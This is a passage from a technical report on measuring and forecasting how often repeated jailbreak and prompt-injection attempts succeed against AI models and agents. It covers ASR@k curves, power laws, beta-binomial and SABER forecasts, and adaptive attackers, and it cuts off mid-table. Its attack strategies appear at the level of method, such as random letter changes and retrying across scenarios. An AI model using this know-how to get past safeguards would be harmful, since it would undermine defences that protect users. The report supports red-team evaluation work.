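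How to read the curve depends on whether the testers reran a single attack, which is unclear. If they did, differences between attacks add to the spread, and an attacker with 100 different attacks would do better than 63%. If they drew a new attack at random each time, only differences between scenarios make the curve rise more slowly.

In either case, ASR@100 describes an attacker who stays with one scenario. An attacker who doesn't care which target they compromise can make each attempt on a new scenario chosen at random. Each attempt then succeeds with probability m, the average p, however p varies, so the simple formula is correct when it uses m. Feng and colleagues derive both cases. With the Opus 4.5 figures, making 100 attempts on one random scenario gives a 63% chance of at least one success, while making one attempt on each of 100 random scenarios gives a 99% chance.

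Moving on after a failure is also the best way to succeed in as many scenarios as possible. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves this for language models working through a pool of problems with a fixed total number of attempts. For any mixing distribution, the best policy is to try each problem once, then repeat with those still unsolved. A problem that remains unsolved after several attempts is probably hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a different one. The experiments used coding, mathematics and reasoning tasks rather than attacks, but the proof uses only the success probabilities. A curve that flattens within each scenario should therefore not do much to reassure a company that runs agents for thousands of customers.

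### Why the average follows a power law

The slow rise at high k has a surprisingly regular shape. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let language models make 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of each harmful request, and eventually got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both experiments, the results for most models lay close to the curve

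−log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. When ASR@k is close to 100%, −log(ASR@k) is almost the same as 1 − ASR@k, the share of scenarios in which every attempt has failed so far. A power law means that this share shrinks by the same factor each time k grows tenfold. With b = 0.3, the factor is about one half.

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that this is odd, because in a single scenario (1 − p)^k shrinks by the same factor with each added attempt. At a p of 1%, it drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000, whereas a power law with b = 0.3 would only halve it. They plotted the existing data separately for each of 128 of the mathematics problems and 159 of the harmful requests. Every individual curve fell exponentially, as the formula requires, but their average followed a power law.

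Scenarios with a very small p explain the shape of the curve. After k attempts, the attack has almost certainly worked wherever p is well above 1/k and almost certainly failed wherever p is well below it. The share of scenarios where the attack has not yet worked is therefore roughly the share with a p below 1/k, which is 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. Suppose that half of the scenarios below 1% are also below 0.1%, half of those are below 0.01%, and so on. Then each tenfold increase in k only halves the remaining share. Within each scenario, the chance that the attack has not yet worked falls exponentially, but the overall share falls more slowly because the scenarios that remain are increasingly the harder ones.

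Schaeffer and colleagues turn this into two theorems. The first gives a sufficient condition. If the density of the mixing distribution near zero behaves like C × p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

−log(ASR@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as k grows. Γ is the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. To see where the result comes from, note that when k is large, only values of p up to a small multiple of 1/k contribute noticeably to the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p). For such small values, (1 − p)^k is nearly e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp turns the integral into C × k^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1) e^(−u), and that last integral is the definition of Γ(b).

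The second theorem is the converse. If −log(ASR@k) approaches A × k^(−b) for large k, then the density near zero must approach (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1). This requires the density to behave smoothly near zero and no scenario to have a p of exactly zero. Together, the theorems mean that the late part of the curve depends only on how many scenarios are nearly invulnerable. Whether the rest have a p of 5% or 50% doesn't affect the exponent.

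The exponent b describes how the density of scenarios changes as p approaches zero. The density is level when b is 1, falls when b is above 1, and rises when b is below 1. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, b is 1 and ASR@k is exactly k/(k + 1). That is 91% at ten attempts, whereas the simple formula with the average p of 50% gives 99.9%. The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted are all below 1. They range from 0.19 to 0.37 for the mathematics problems, rising with model size, and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the harmful requests.

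An exponent below 1 also rules out a popular summary, the expected number of attempts to the first success, because its average over all scenarios is infinite, as Meir and colleagues note. In a real test the average is finite, but a handful of the hardest scenarios determine it, and adding a few more of them could change it by any amount. A statement such as "the attack needs 400 attempts on average" therefore means very little for such a set of scenarios.

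One model in the jailbreak data, Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. The share of requests without a success after k attempts fell faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the missing left tail. The attack worked on every request within the permitted 10,000 attempts, so there were no nearly invulnerable scenarios to slow the average decline. A tester who assumed a power law for such a model would underestimate how quickly an attacker gets through.

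No finite test follows a power law forever. With 159 requests, there is a smallest non-zero p, and once k is far above its inverse, the average falls exponentially too. The power law describes only some range of k, and the Llama result is an example of a test reaching the end of that range. The exponent also depends on who chose the scenarios. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern is common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers take more interest in results that show it. An organisation whose agent does only a few similar jobs may have a very different mixing distribution from a benchmark's.

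### The Beta distribution

The most convenient model for the spread is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its two positive parameters determine both the average, which is α/(α + β), and the spread, which narrows as α + β grows. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k gives another function of the same form, with β + k in place of β, so the integral has an exact solution:

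ASR@k = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)]

For whole numbers of attempts, the fraction equals a product that a spreadsheet can handle:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. After j failures in a randomly chosen scenario, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is therefore α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.2 and β = 3.8, this chance starts at 5% and falls to 1.4% after ten failures and 0.19% after 100. It falls because the failures are evidence that the scenario was hard to attack from the start, not because the agent has become safer.

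For large k, the formula approaches

ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

This is the power law again, with exponent α, which follows from the theorems for a density that behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. With the same α and β, the approximation gives 19.4% at ten attempts, compared with 23.9% from the exact formula. At 100 attempts, the two differ by at most half a percentage point.

The table compares four populations of scenarios, all with an average p of 5%.

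| How p varies across scenarios | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every scenario | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| Beta, α = 1 and β = 19 | 5.0% | 34.5% | 84.0% | 98.1% |
| Beta, α = 0.2 and β = 3.8 | 5.0% | 23.9% | 49.5% | 67.9% |
| 20% in a quarter of scenarios, zero in the rest | 5.0% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

A single-attempt test can't distinguish these populations of scenarios. After 1,000 attempts, the agent is almost certain to be compromised in one population but has only a one-in-four chance of being compromised in another.

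A small α makes the risk grow slowly at high k. To halve the share of scenarios that remain uncompromised, an attacker must multiply the number of attempts by 2^(1/α), which is 2 when α is 1, 4 when α is 0.5 and 32 when α is 0.2. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means the risk grows rapidly, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice, but real data may not follow it. The three published figures for Opus 4.5 don't. A Beta distribution that matches the results at one and ten attempts gives about 85% at 100 attempts, while the measured figure is 63%. Estimating α and β from test counts and using them to predict beyond the data is a separate topic.

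### Why a weaker attack can overtake a stronger one

When two attacks on the same model have different mixing distributions, the one more likely to succeed on a single attempt may be less likely to succeed at least once over many attempts. Suppose attack A works half the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the others, while attack B works 2% of the time in every scenario. On the first attempt, A succeeds in 10% of cases and B in 2%. But A's cumulative success rate can never exceed 20%, and B's is higher from the 12th attempt on.

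Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One attack, ADV-LLM, generated its hostile endings using training on another model, Llama 3 8B. The other only changed letters and capitalization at random. The trained attack did better on a single attempt, but the random one had overtaken it by the 15th, and the gap kept widening.

| Attack on GPT-4.1-mini | ASR@200 | ASR@1,000 |
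|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| Random changes to letters | 83.3% | 92.6% |

Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the share of requests that had withstood ADV-LLM fell by a quarter, from 33.1% to 24.8% (a power-law exponent of about 0.18). For the random attack, it fell by more than half, from 16.7% to 7.4% (an exponent of about 0.51). ADV-LLM seems to have worked well on a certain kind of request and been nearly useless on the rest, while random changes had a small chance of working on almost any request. The two attacks rank the same way at 200 and 1,000 attempts under the other grader that Feng and colleagues used, so the ranking is unlikely to be a quirk of one grader.

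A tester who reports only the attack with the highest single-attempt success rate could miss the one that a persistent attacker would prefer. It's safer to compare attacks at the number of attempts the attacker can make.

The ranking of two defences can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an attempt's chance of success, p, is 10% in every scenario, and two defences each cut the average p, and therefore ASR@1, to 1%. The first makes the attack impossible in nine scenarios out of ten and has no effect in the tenth. The second divides p by ten everywhere. Within 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds in 10% of scenarios against the first defence and in 63% against the second. The better choice also depends on whether the attacker can find the scenarios that the first defence leaves open, because there each attempt still has a 10% chance of success.

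### Scenarios in which the attack never works

Under a Beta distribution every scenario has some chance of compromise, so ASR@k always approaches 100% in the end. Real agents can have scenarios where no number of attempts will help. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email and the agent has no tool for sending email, p is zero. A filter that always blocks a certain action has the same effect. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding an immune share, π, to the model. The other scenarios follow a Beta distribution as before, and

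ASR@k = (1 − π) × [the Beta formula for ASR@k]

The curve now levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%. It also stops being a power law, which is why the second theorem excludes scenarios where p is zero. On a plot with logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, −log(ASR@k) flattens towards −log(1 − π).

Scenarios with a very low p produce nearly the same curve as immune ones until the number of attempts is large, so a curve that levels off doesn't establish that any scenarios are immune. The measured figures for Opus 4.5 are 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at 100. A crude model in which p is 7.7% in 61% of scenarios and zero in the other 39% gives 4.7%, 33.6% and 61.0%. Changing the zero to 0.05% gives 4.7%, 33.8% and 62.9%, which is just as good a match. With more attempts, the two models diverge. The first stays at 61%, while the second reaches 76% at 1,000 attempts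 and 99.7% at 10,000.

Neither population is likely to be the real one, since three published averages can't determine a distribution. But they show that an immune share estimated from 100 attempts per scenario is an estimate of the share of scenarios with a p well below 1%. To claim that scenarios are truly immune, a developer needs a reason other than the attempt counts, such as the missing email tool. That reason holds only while the agent's tools and permissions stay the same.

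### Reporting the spread with the average

Since populations with the same average can differ so much at high k, a test report should include something about the spread. The obvious candidate is the standard deviation of p across scenarios. A tester can calculate it without the distortion from run-to-run luck by rearranging the expression for two attempts:

variance of p = 2m − m² − ASR@2

Here m and ASR@2 are the averages of the subset estimates for one and two attempts.

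But the standard deviation alone isn't enough to predict ASR at high k. In the table of four populations, the Beta distribution with α = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for the population in which three quarters of scenarios are immune. Yet the Beta distribution's ASR@100 is almost twice as high. ASR at high k depends on how many scenarios have a p near zero, but a few scenarios with a high p can dominate the standard deviation.

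The raw counts for each scenario, c successes in n attempts, are the most useful results to publish. Readers can then compute ASR@k for every k up to n, compare two attacks at the number of attempts they care about, and check whether a few scenarios account for most of the successes. If the counts are too sensitive or too bulky to publish, a short table with ASR@k at several values of k, n, and the share of scenarios with no successes conveys most of the same information.

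The counts have to come from a fixed number of attempts. Stopping work on a scenario at the first success saves money and still shows how many attempts were necessary, but treating one success in T attempts as a rate of 1/T tends to overestimate p. If p is 1%, this rate averages 4.65%, because the occasional lucky success on the first or second attempt counts as 100% or 50%. In the jailbreak experiments, Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues, who reused the data, consider the effect of stopping early on their conclusions minor, but suspect that it explains why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less well for the jailbreak data than for the mathematics problems. A tester who has stopped early can still record T and estimate ASR@k directly, as the share of scenarios in which T was k or less.

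## Forecasting beyond the attempts that were measured

To measure ASR@1,000 directly, a tester must make at least 1,000 attempts in every scenario. AgentDojo has 629 scenarios, so testing one attack on one agent would take 629,000 runs, most of them with several calls to the model. With 50 attempts per scenario, the test would take 31,450 runs. An attacker needs only one scenario to work, so an attacker may be able to make 1,000 attempts even when a tester can't make that many in every scenario.

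Testers therefore measure ASR@k up to 50 or 100 attempts and forecast the rest of the curve. The forecast depends mainly on scenarios where attacks succeed so rarely that the measurement often records no success. For example, if each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, there is a 74% chance that 100 attempts all fail but a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds. Any forecast has to include a guess about how many of the scenarios with no recorded success have a small chance of success like this one.

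### Extending a straight line

The most common method starts from the power law that Hughes and colleagues observed, −log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(−log(ASR@k)) ≈ log a − b × log k

which is a straight line when plotted against log k. The tester estimates ASR@k for every k up to n, fits a line by least squares and extends it to 1,000.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify four faults in this kind of fit, two of which concern the fitted points. Least squares treats the points as independent measurements, but they all come from the same attempts. In a single scenario, the number of successes determines the estimate for every k, so 100 points contain no more information than one. Least squares also treats the points as equally precise, but if each attempt has a 1% chance of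 success and 100 attempts are measured, the standard error for one scenario is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 percentage points at k = 100.

The other two faults concern the power law. Some data, such as the jailbreak results for Llama 3 8B, don't follow one. Where a power law holds, it may hold only after more attempts than the tester made. Suppose the share of scenarios without a success after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term dominates when k is small, and the second when k is large. A power law fitted to the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.5% of scenarios will remain after 1,000, but the true share is 5.1%.

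Kazdan and colleagues tested a version that fits the line to the logarithm of pass@k itself, and its forecasts often exceeded 100%. The double logarithm that Hughes and colleagues used prevents this, but the four faults still apply.

### Fitting a Beta distribution to the counts

Kazdan and colleagues instead model how p varies across scenarios. They assume a Beta distribution and choose the α and β that best explain the recorded counts. For a randomly chosen scenario, the probability of exactly c successes in n attempts is then

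C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B(x, y) = Γ(x) × Γ(y) / Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. A computer multiplies these probabilities over all the scenarios and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. Putting them into the Beta formula for ASR@k gives a forecast for any k.

The beta-binomial fit allows for the uncertainty in each observed rate, c/n. Fitting the Beta distribution directly to these rates would treat a scenario with no successes in 100 attempts as having a p of zero, although its p could be as high as 3%. Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with the observed rates of zero by sorting the rates into bins, but Kazdan and colleagues found that this puts too much weight on very low values of p and consistently underestimates pass@k at high k.

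The fit requires some successful attempts. If every attempt in every scenario fails, every value of p in the best-fitting distribution is zero, so the forecast is zero for any k. The upper bounds for zero successes are therefore more useful than a fitted curve for an agent that has resisted every attempt.

Kazdan and colleagues also change which scenarios get the attempts. At high k it makes no difference whether an easy scenario has a p of 25% or 75%, because the attack will succeed in either case. Their procedure therefore makes each new attempt in the scenario with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. To justify this, they calculate the best allocation for a tester who already knows every p and uses the plug-in estimator. The number of attempts in a scenario should be proportional to

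√[p × (1 − p)^(2k−1)]

This is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.05% when k is 1,000.

Choosing scenarios by their results doesn't bias the fit, even though stopping at the first success biases the observed rate. Because the choice depends only on outcomes already recorded, it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β, so the best-fitting values stay the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to the subset estimator, which still needs a fixed number of attempts per scenario.

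In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues made 256 attempts in total at 64 problems, with p drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and forecast pass@1,000. The typical error was 0.4 percentage points when every problem got four attempts and 0.2 points when the sampling procedure gave the hardest problems more. This was an easy test, since a uniform distribution is itself a Beta distribution. The method also gave the most accurate forecasts on real coding, mathematics and jailbreak data, although Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the sampling procedure contributed. When most problems are hard, the procedure spreads its attempts almost evenly and gains little. This is likely to happen with a well-defended agent, because most attacks on it fail in most scenarios.

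### SABER

Feng and colleagues fit the same beta-binomial distribution but use less of it. Their method, SABER, takes ASR@n directly from the data and uses the fitted α only to extend the curve. At high k, the share of scenarios without a success is proportional to k^(−α). Going from n to k attempts therefore multiplies that share by (n/k)^α, and

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

Because the forecast starts at a measured value, β drops out, and a poor fit at low k affects the forecast less. A larger α makes the forecast rise faster. For example, the fitted α on GPT-4.1-mini was 0.16 for the trained attack, ADV-LLM, and 0.37 for random changes to letters. Starting from the measured success rates of 66.9% and 83.3% at 200 attempts, the formula gives 74.4% and 90.8% at 1,000, compared with measured rates of 75.2% and 92.6%.

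SABER's main test covered twelve combinations of attack, model and grader. For each attack and model, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 harmful requests to measure ASR@1,000 accurately. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request and made a forecast, repeating the draw five times. SABER's forecasts missed the true value by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimator. SABER's largest average error in any combination was 6 points.

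This is good evidence that the method works for attacks that often succeed. The fitted distributions imply average single-attempt success rates between 3% and 68%, so 100 attempts per request produced plenty of successes. In half of the combinations, ASR@1,000 was above 97%, which left little room to overestimate it. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, too high in two and exact in one, so its errors mostly made the models look safer than they were. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the combinations. These results don't show how well SABER would work for an agent whose p is below 0.1% in almost every scenario.

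Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts at which ASR reaches a target τ:

k ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Feng and colleagues tried this in three cases with 200 measured attempts and a target of 95%. They forecast 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. All three targets were close to the measured range. Further out, the exponent 1/α makes the forecast extremely sensitive to α. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, an α of 0.16 gives 27 million attempts to reach 95%, but 0.15 gives 60 million and 0.17 gives 14 million.

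A software package from Feng and colleagues does both calculations and adds a confidence interval. In the paper, the interval for the anchored forecast comes from putting the upper and lower limits for α into the formula. The interval therefore accounts for error in α but not for the possibility that p doesn't follow a Beta distribution.

### A test up to 10,000 attempts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested that possibility with 400 harmful requests and two small Qwen models. The attack added random noise to the model's internal representation of each request, which requires access to the model's weights. Biroli fitted several curves to the results for up to 100 noisy variants of each request and compared the curves' forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 variants.

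The best forecasts came from assuming that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This log-normal distribution has fewer values of p near zero than any Beta distribution, so at high k the share of requests still unbroken falls faster than a power law. The power-law exponent should therefore increase with k, and in the data it rose from 0.1 at two variants to above 2 at several hundred. Beyond the fitted range, Biroli's forecast of the unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models, while the Beta forecast was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

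Biroli's fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as in the run it predicted. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the shape of the mixing distribution than about what a tester can learn from 100 attempts.

The choice of grader also affected the curves. One automatic grader marked 4.4% of the responses as harmful and another marked 0.3%. A human check of responses from one of the models confirmed 14% of the first grader's positives and 79% of the second's. The log-normal forecast was more accurate than the Beta forecast with either grader, but with the first grader, both forecasts mostly predicted the grader's mistakes. Because false positives accumulate over retries, an accurate forecast of graded results can still badly overstate the risk.

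### Forecasting from the most dangerous inputs

An attacker who writes a new variant for every attempt may need only one variant that works well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst of many inputs will be in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their k is the number of different inputs, not retries of the same one, so the method suits an attacker with a large pool of prompts or a model with many users.

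The tester first measures p for each of several hundred inputs and converts it to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If ψ is the score that only one input in N exceeds, then

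log(1/N) = aψ + b

where a and b come from the fit. Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives the expected p of the worst input among N.

The result is that −log p for the worst input follows a power law in the number of inputs. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a p of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 0.1%. Then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in inputs, the worst of 10,000 has a p of 0.56% and the worst of 100,000 has a p of 2.1%.

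Jones and colleagues could measure very low values of p because they mostly calculated them from token probabilities instead of counting successes. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can multiply them to find the chance of one specific output, even if it's one in a billion. In the main experiments, this output was a sentence with instructions for making a dangerous substance. But a model could express the same instructions in many other ways, and each adds to the true p. Calculating p is even harder for an agent, because an attack may succeed through many different sequences of tool calls, and what the tools return affects the probabilities.

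Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a forecast from a bell curve fitted to all the scores was too low in 72%. They also tested a more realistic version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled responses and checked them for a keyword. In three quarters of cases, this version correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

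The same fit can estimate the chance that at least one of N different inputs succeeds, by simulating N values of p and applying the formula for a pool of techniques. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single input was likely to work. Each of their forecasts uses only ten data points, so a different sample of inputs can change the result greatly. Jones and colleagues also assume that later inputs come from the same source as the tested ones, which wouldn't be true of an attacker who improves the prompts.

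### What the counts can't determine

All the forecasts from success counts depend on an assumption about the mixing distribution, and testing more scenarios would not remove the need for it. Singh and Singh proved this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (September 2026). They consider a test that draws scenarios at random from a population, makes n attempts in each, and records how many scenarios had each number of successes from 0 to n.

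The expected share of scenarios with c successes is the average of C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c), which is a polynomial in p of degree n. Even with infinitely many scenarios, the tester would learn only the averages of p, p², ..., p^n, which are the first n moments of the mixing distribution. These moments determine ASR@k exactly for k up to n. For larger k, expanding (1 − p)^k produces powers of p higher than n, and the counts don't determine their averages.

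For example, p might be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 in one population, while in another it is 21.1% in half of the scenarios and 78.9% in the other half. With three attempts per scenario, the probability of getting zero, one, two or three successes is exactly 25% each in both populations, so testing more scenarios this way cannot distinguish them. After ten attempts, the share of scenarios without a success is 9.1% in the first population and 4.7% in the second. After 100, it is 1% in the first and less than one in a billion in the second.

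Singh and Singh construct such a pair for n = 64. The first population is again uniform. The second needs only 33 separate values of p, the lowest about 0.13%, which they choose with a standard method for replacing an integral by a weighted sum. With 64 attempts per scenario, the two populations produce identical counts. At 1,000 attempts they still almost agree, with 0.100% and 0.092% of scenarios unbroken. At 10,000 attempts, one scenario in 10,000 remains unbroken in the first population and less than one in 100 million in the second. The unbroken share follows a power law indefinitely in the first population, but eventually falls exponentially in the second because no scenario there has a p below about 0.13%.

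One exception is when the counts are exactly what a single shared p would produce, because the variance of p is then zero and no other distribution fits. In general, testing more scenarios makes the known moments more precise, but adding new moments requires more attempts per scenario. Giving the hardest scenarios extra attempts changes what the tester observes, but Singh and Singh point out that it doesn't by itself make a distant forecast independent of the model.

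To see how much this matters in practice, they used the data from Brown and colleagues, which record 10,000 attempts at each problem. They calculated the counts that an endless supply of similar problems would produce at 16 or 64 attempts each, then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 (the share of problems still unsolved) that are compatible with those counts.

| Problems and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
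|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

At 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate is between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest. A larger factor doesn't necessarily matter more for security. If these were attacks, the factor of 2,612 would mean an ASR@1,000 between 92% and almost 100%, which is alarming at either end, while the factor of 1.5, for CodeContests, would mean an ASR@1,000 between 22% and 50%.

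The ranges at 64 attempts are much narrower, but they assume that the tester knows the counts for the whole population exactly. For a finite test, Singh and Singh give a rougher interval that makes no assumption about how p varies. If R is the share of scenarios without a success after n attempts, the share after a larger number of attempts k lies between R^(k/n), reached if every scenario has the same p, and R, reached if all the remaining scenarios are immune. The tester uses the lower end of R's confidence interval for the lower bound and the upper end for the upper bound. In simulated tests the size of the first row (128 problems with 16 attempts at each), the typical 95% interval for the failure rate at 1,000 attempts ran from practically zero to 42%.

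The theorem also affects how testers should divide a fixed number of attempts among scenarios. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 attempts and found that the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts in each of 1,000 scenarios. That allocation is best if p follows a Beta distribution, but it gives testers almost no way to check that assumption. A tester who wants to check it should make several hundred attempts in at least some scenarios.

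Singh and Singh accept that a power law or a beta-binomial fit can be useful for forecasting, especially if it has correctly predicted results that the tester held back. They ask testers to report three things separately: direct estimates for k up to n, the range that the counts allow beyond n, and any model-based forecast, labelled with its model. Their own beta-binomial fits at n = 64 show why. For the two MATH sets, the fits overstated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by 33% and 43%. For GSM8K, they understated it at least 85-fold, although the resulting error in pass@1,000 was only a fraction of a percentage point.

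### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1,000 attempts

The Decoder reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 only up to 100 attempts, where the rate was 63.0%. The forecasts below are this report's own calculations from the three published averages, not figures from Anthropic or Gray Swan. They assume that attempts are independent and that the probability of success per attempt, p, is fixed within each scenario.

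| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not published |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.37 and β = 7.4 | 4.7% | 27.5% | 63.0% | 84% |
| 37% of scenarios immune, p of 7.5% in the rest | 4.7% | 34.0% | 63.0% | 63% |
| Straight line through the last two results | 7.6% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 82% |
| p of 7.8% in 60% of scenarios, 0.08% in 40% | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 82% |

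The Beta distribution and the model with immune scenarios both match the results at one and 100 attempts, but their forecasts for 1,000 attempts differ by 21 percentage points. Neither was fitted to the result at ten attempts, so that result can be used to check them. The immune model misses it by 0.4 points and the Beta distribution by six. This is a reason to doubt the Beta distribution's forecast of 84%, but the model in the last row matches all three results without any immune scenarios.

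That last model is also the most pessimistic one possible. Without the results at one and ten attempts, the simple bounds would allow anything from 63% to over 99.99% at 1,000 attempts. Any mixing distribution that exactly reproduces all three published averages gives between 63% and about 82%. But the upper end is sensitive to rounding. It would be 72% if the true single-attempt rate were 4.65% instead of 4.7%, and 88% if the rate were 4.75%.

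A tester with access to the agent could settle much of this with a few thousand more runs. The immune model and the model in the last row disagree only about scenarios where the first 100 attempts all failed. Suppose the tester picks five of those scenarios and makes 900 more attempts in each, for a total of 4,500. If p is 0.08% in such scenarios, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 98%. If all 4,500 fail, the most pessimistic model is very unlikely to be right.

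## Attackers who learn between attempts

Every estimate so far has assumed that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success, p. Kazdan and colleagues state this assumption and note that it excludes attackers who use earlier results to write the next prompt. For these adaptive attackers, the chance of success on the fifth attempt may be quite different from the chance on the first.

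To allow for this, let h_j be the chance that attempt j succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed. The attacker still has no success after k attempts only if the first fails, then the second fails, and so on, which gives

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_k)

The attempts don't have to be independent, because each h_j is conditional on the earlier failures. If every h_j equals p, the formula reduces to the old one. If h_j rises from 1% to 5% and then 10%, the chance of success within three attempts is 15.4%, compared with 3.0% if it stays at 1%.

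Statisticians call h_j the hazard and use it to study how long patients survive or machines keep running. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the misuse of AI agents, measuring time in attack strategies instead of days.

### Estimating h_j from attack logs

A log of attack sequences gives a simple estimate. Divide the number of sequences that first succeed at attempt j by the number that made attempt j at all. Suppose a tester starts 100 sequences, and some stop early because time or money runs out:

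| Attempt | Sequences that made it | First successes | Stopped before the next attempt | Estimated h_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | – | 10% |

The estimated chance of success within three attempts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 35%. This estimate uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each unfinished sequence until the point where it stopped. Counting the 38 unfinished sequences as failures would give 26%, and leaving them out would give 42%.

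The method assumes that the sequences that stopped would have been as likely to succeed with further attempts as those that continued. If attackers give up where the agent looks strongest, the estimate is too high. Without any assumption, the share of sequences that would have succeeded within three attempts could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the unfinished ones would have, to 64%, if all of them would have. A tester can avoid the problem by giving every sequence the same limit and stopping early only after a success, as Talokar and colleagues did with a limit of ten strategies. Up to that limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate equals the share of sequences that have succeeded.

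Some studies instead report the average number of attempts before the first success, counting only sequences that succeeded. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public prompt injection contest, successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions against one kind of detector and 506 against another. Neither figure includes a team that sent thousands of emails and gave up. *SIR* (2026), which tests attacks on agents that operate a computer, uses a similar average with a limit of ten attempts. Such a low limit can hide large differences in p. With a fixed p of 5%, successful sequences would take 5.1 attempts on average, and with a p of 0.5% they would take 5.5. The success rates within ten attempts show the difference much more clearly, at 40% and 5%.

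Grading errors also affect these logs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a grader's verdict ends a sequence, it also determines which responses exist to check later. If a better grader overturns the verdict, the tester should treat the sequence as having stopped early, since nobody knows what the next attempt would have done.

### Why h_j rises or falls

Learning raises h_j, because the attacker drops what failed and builds on what nearly worked. Running out of ideas lowers it, because an attacker with six good techniques will probably try the best ones first and by the tenth attempt may only be rewording them.

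Selection lowers the average h_j even if no attacker changes anything, because the easy scenarios tend to be compromised early and drop out. Suppose p is 20% in half of the scenarios and 1% in the other half, and the attacker repeats the same attack.

| Attempt | Easy scenarios as a share of those still unbroken | h_j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.5% |
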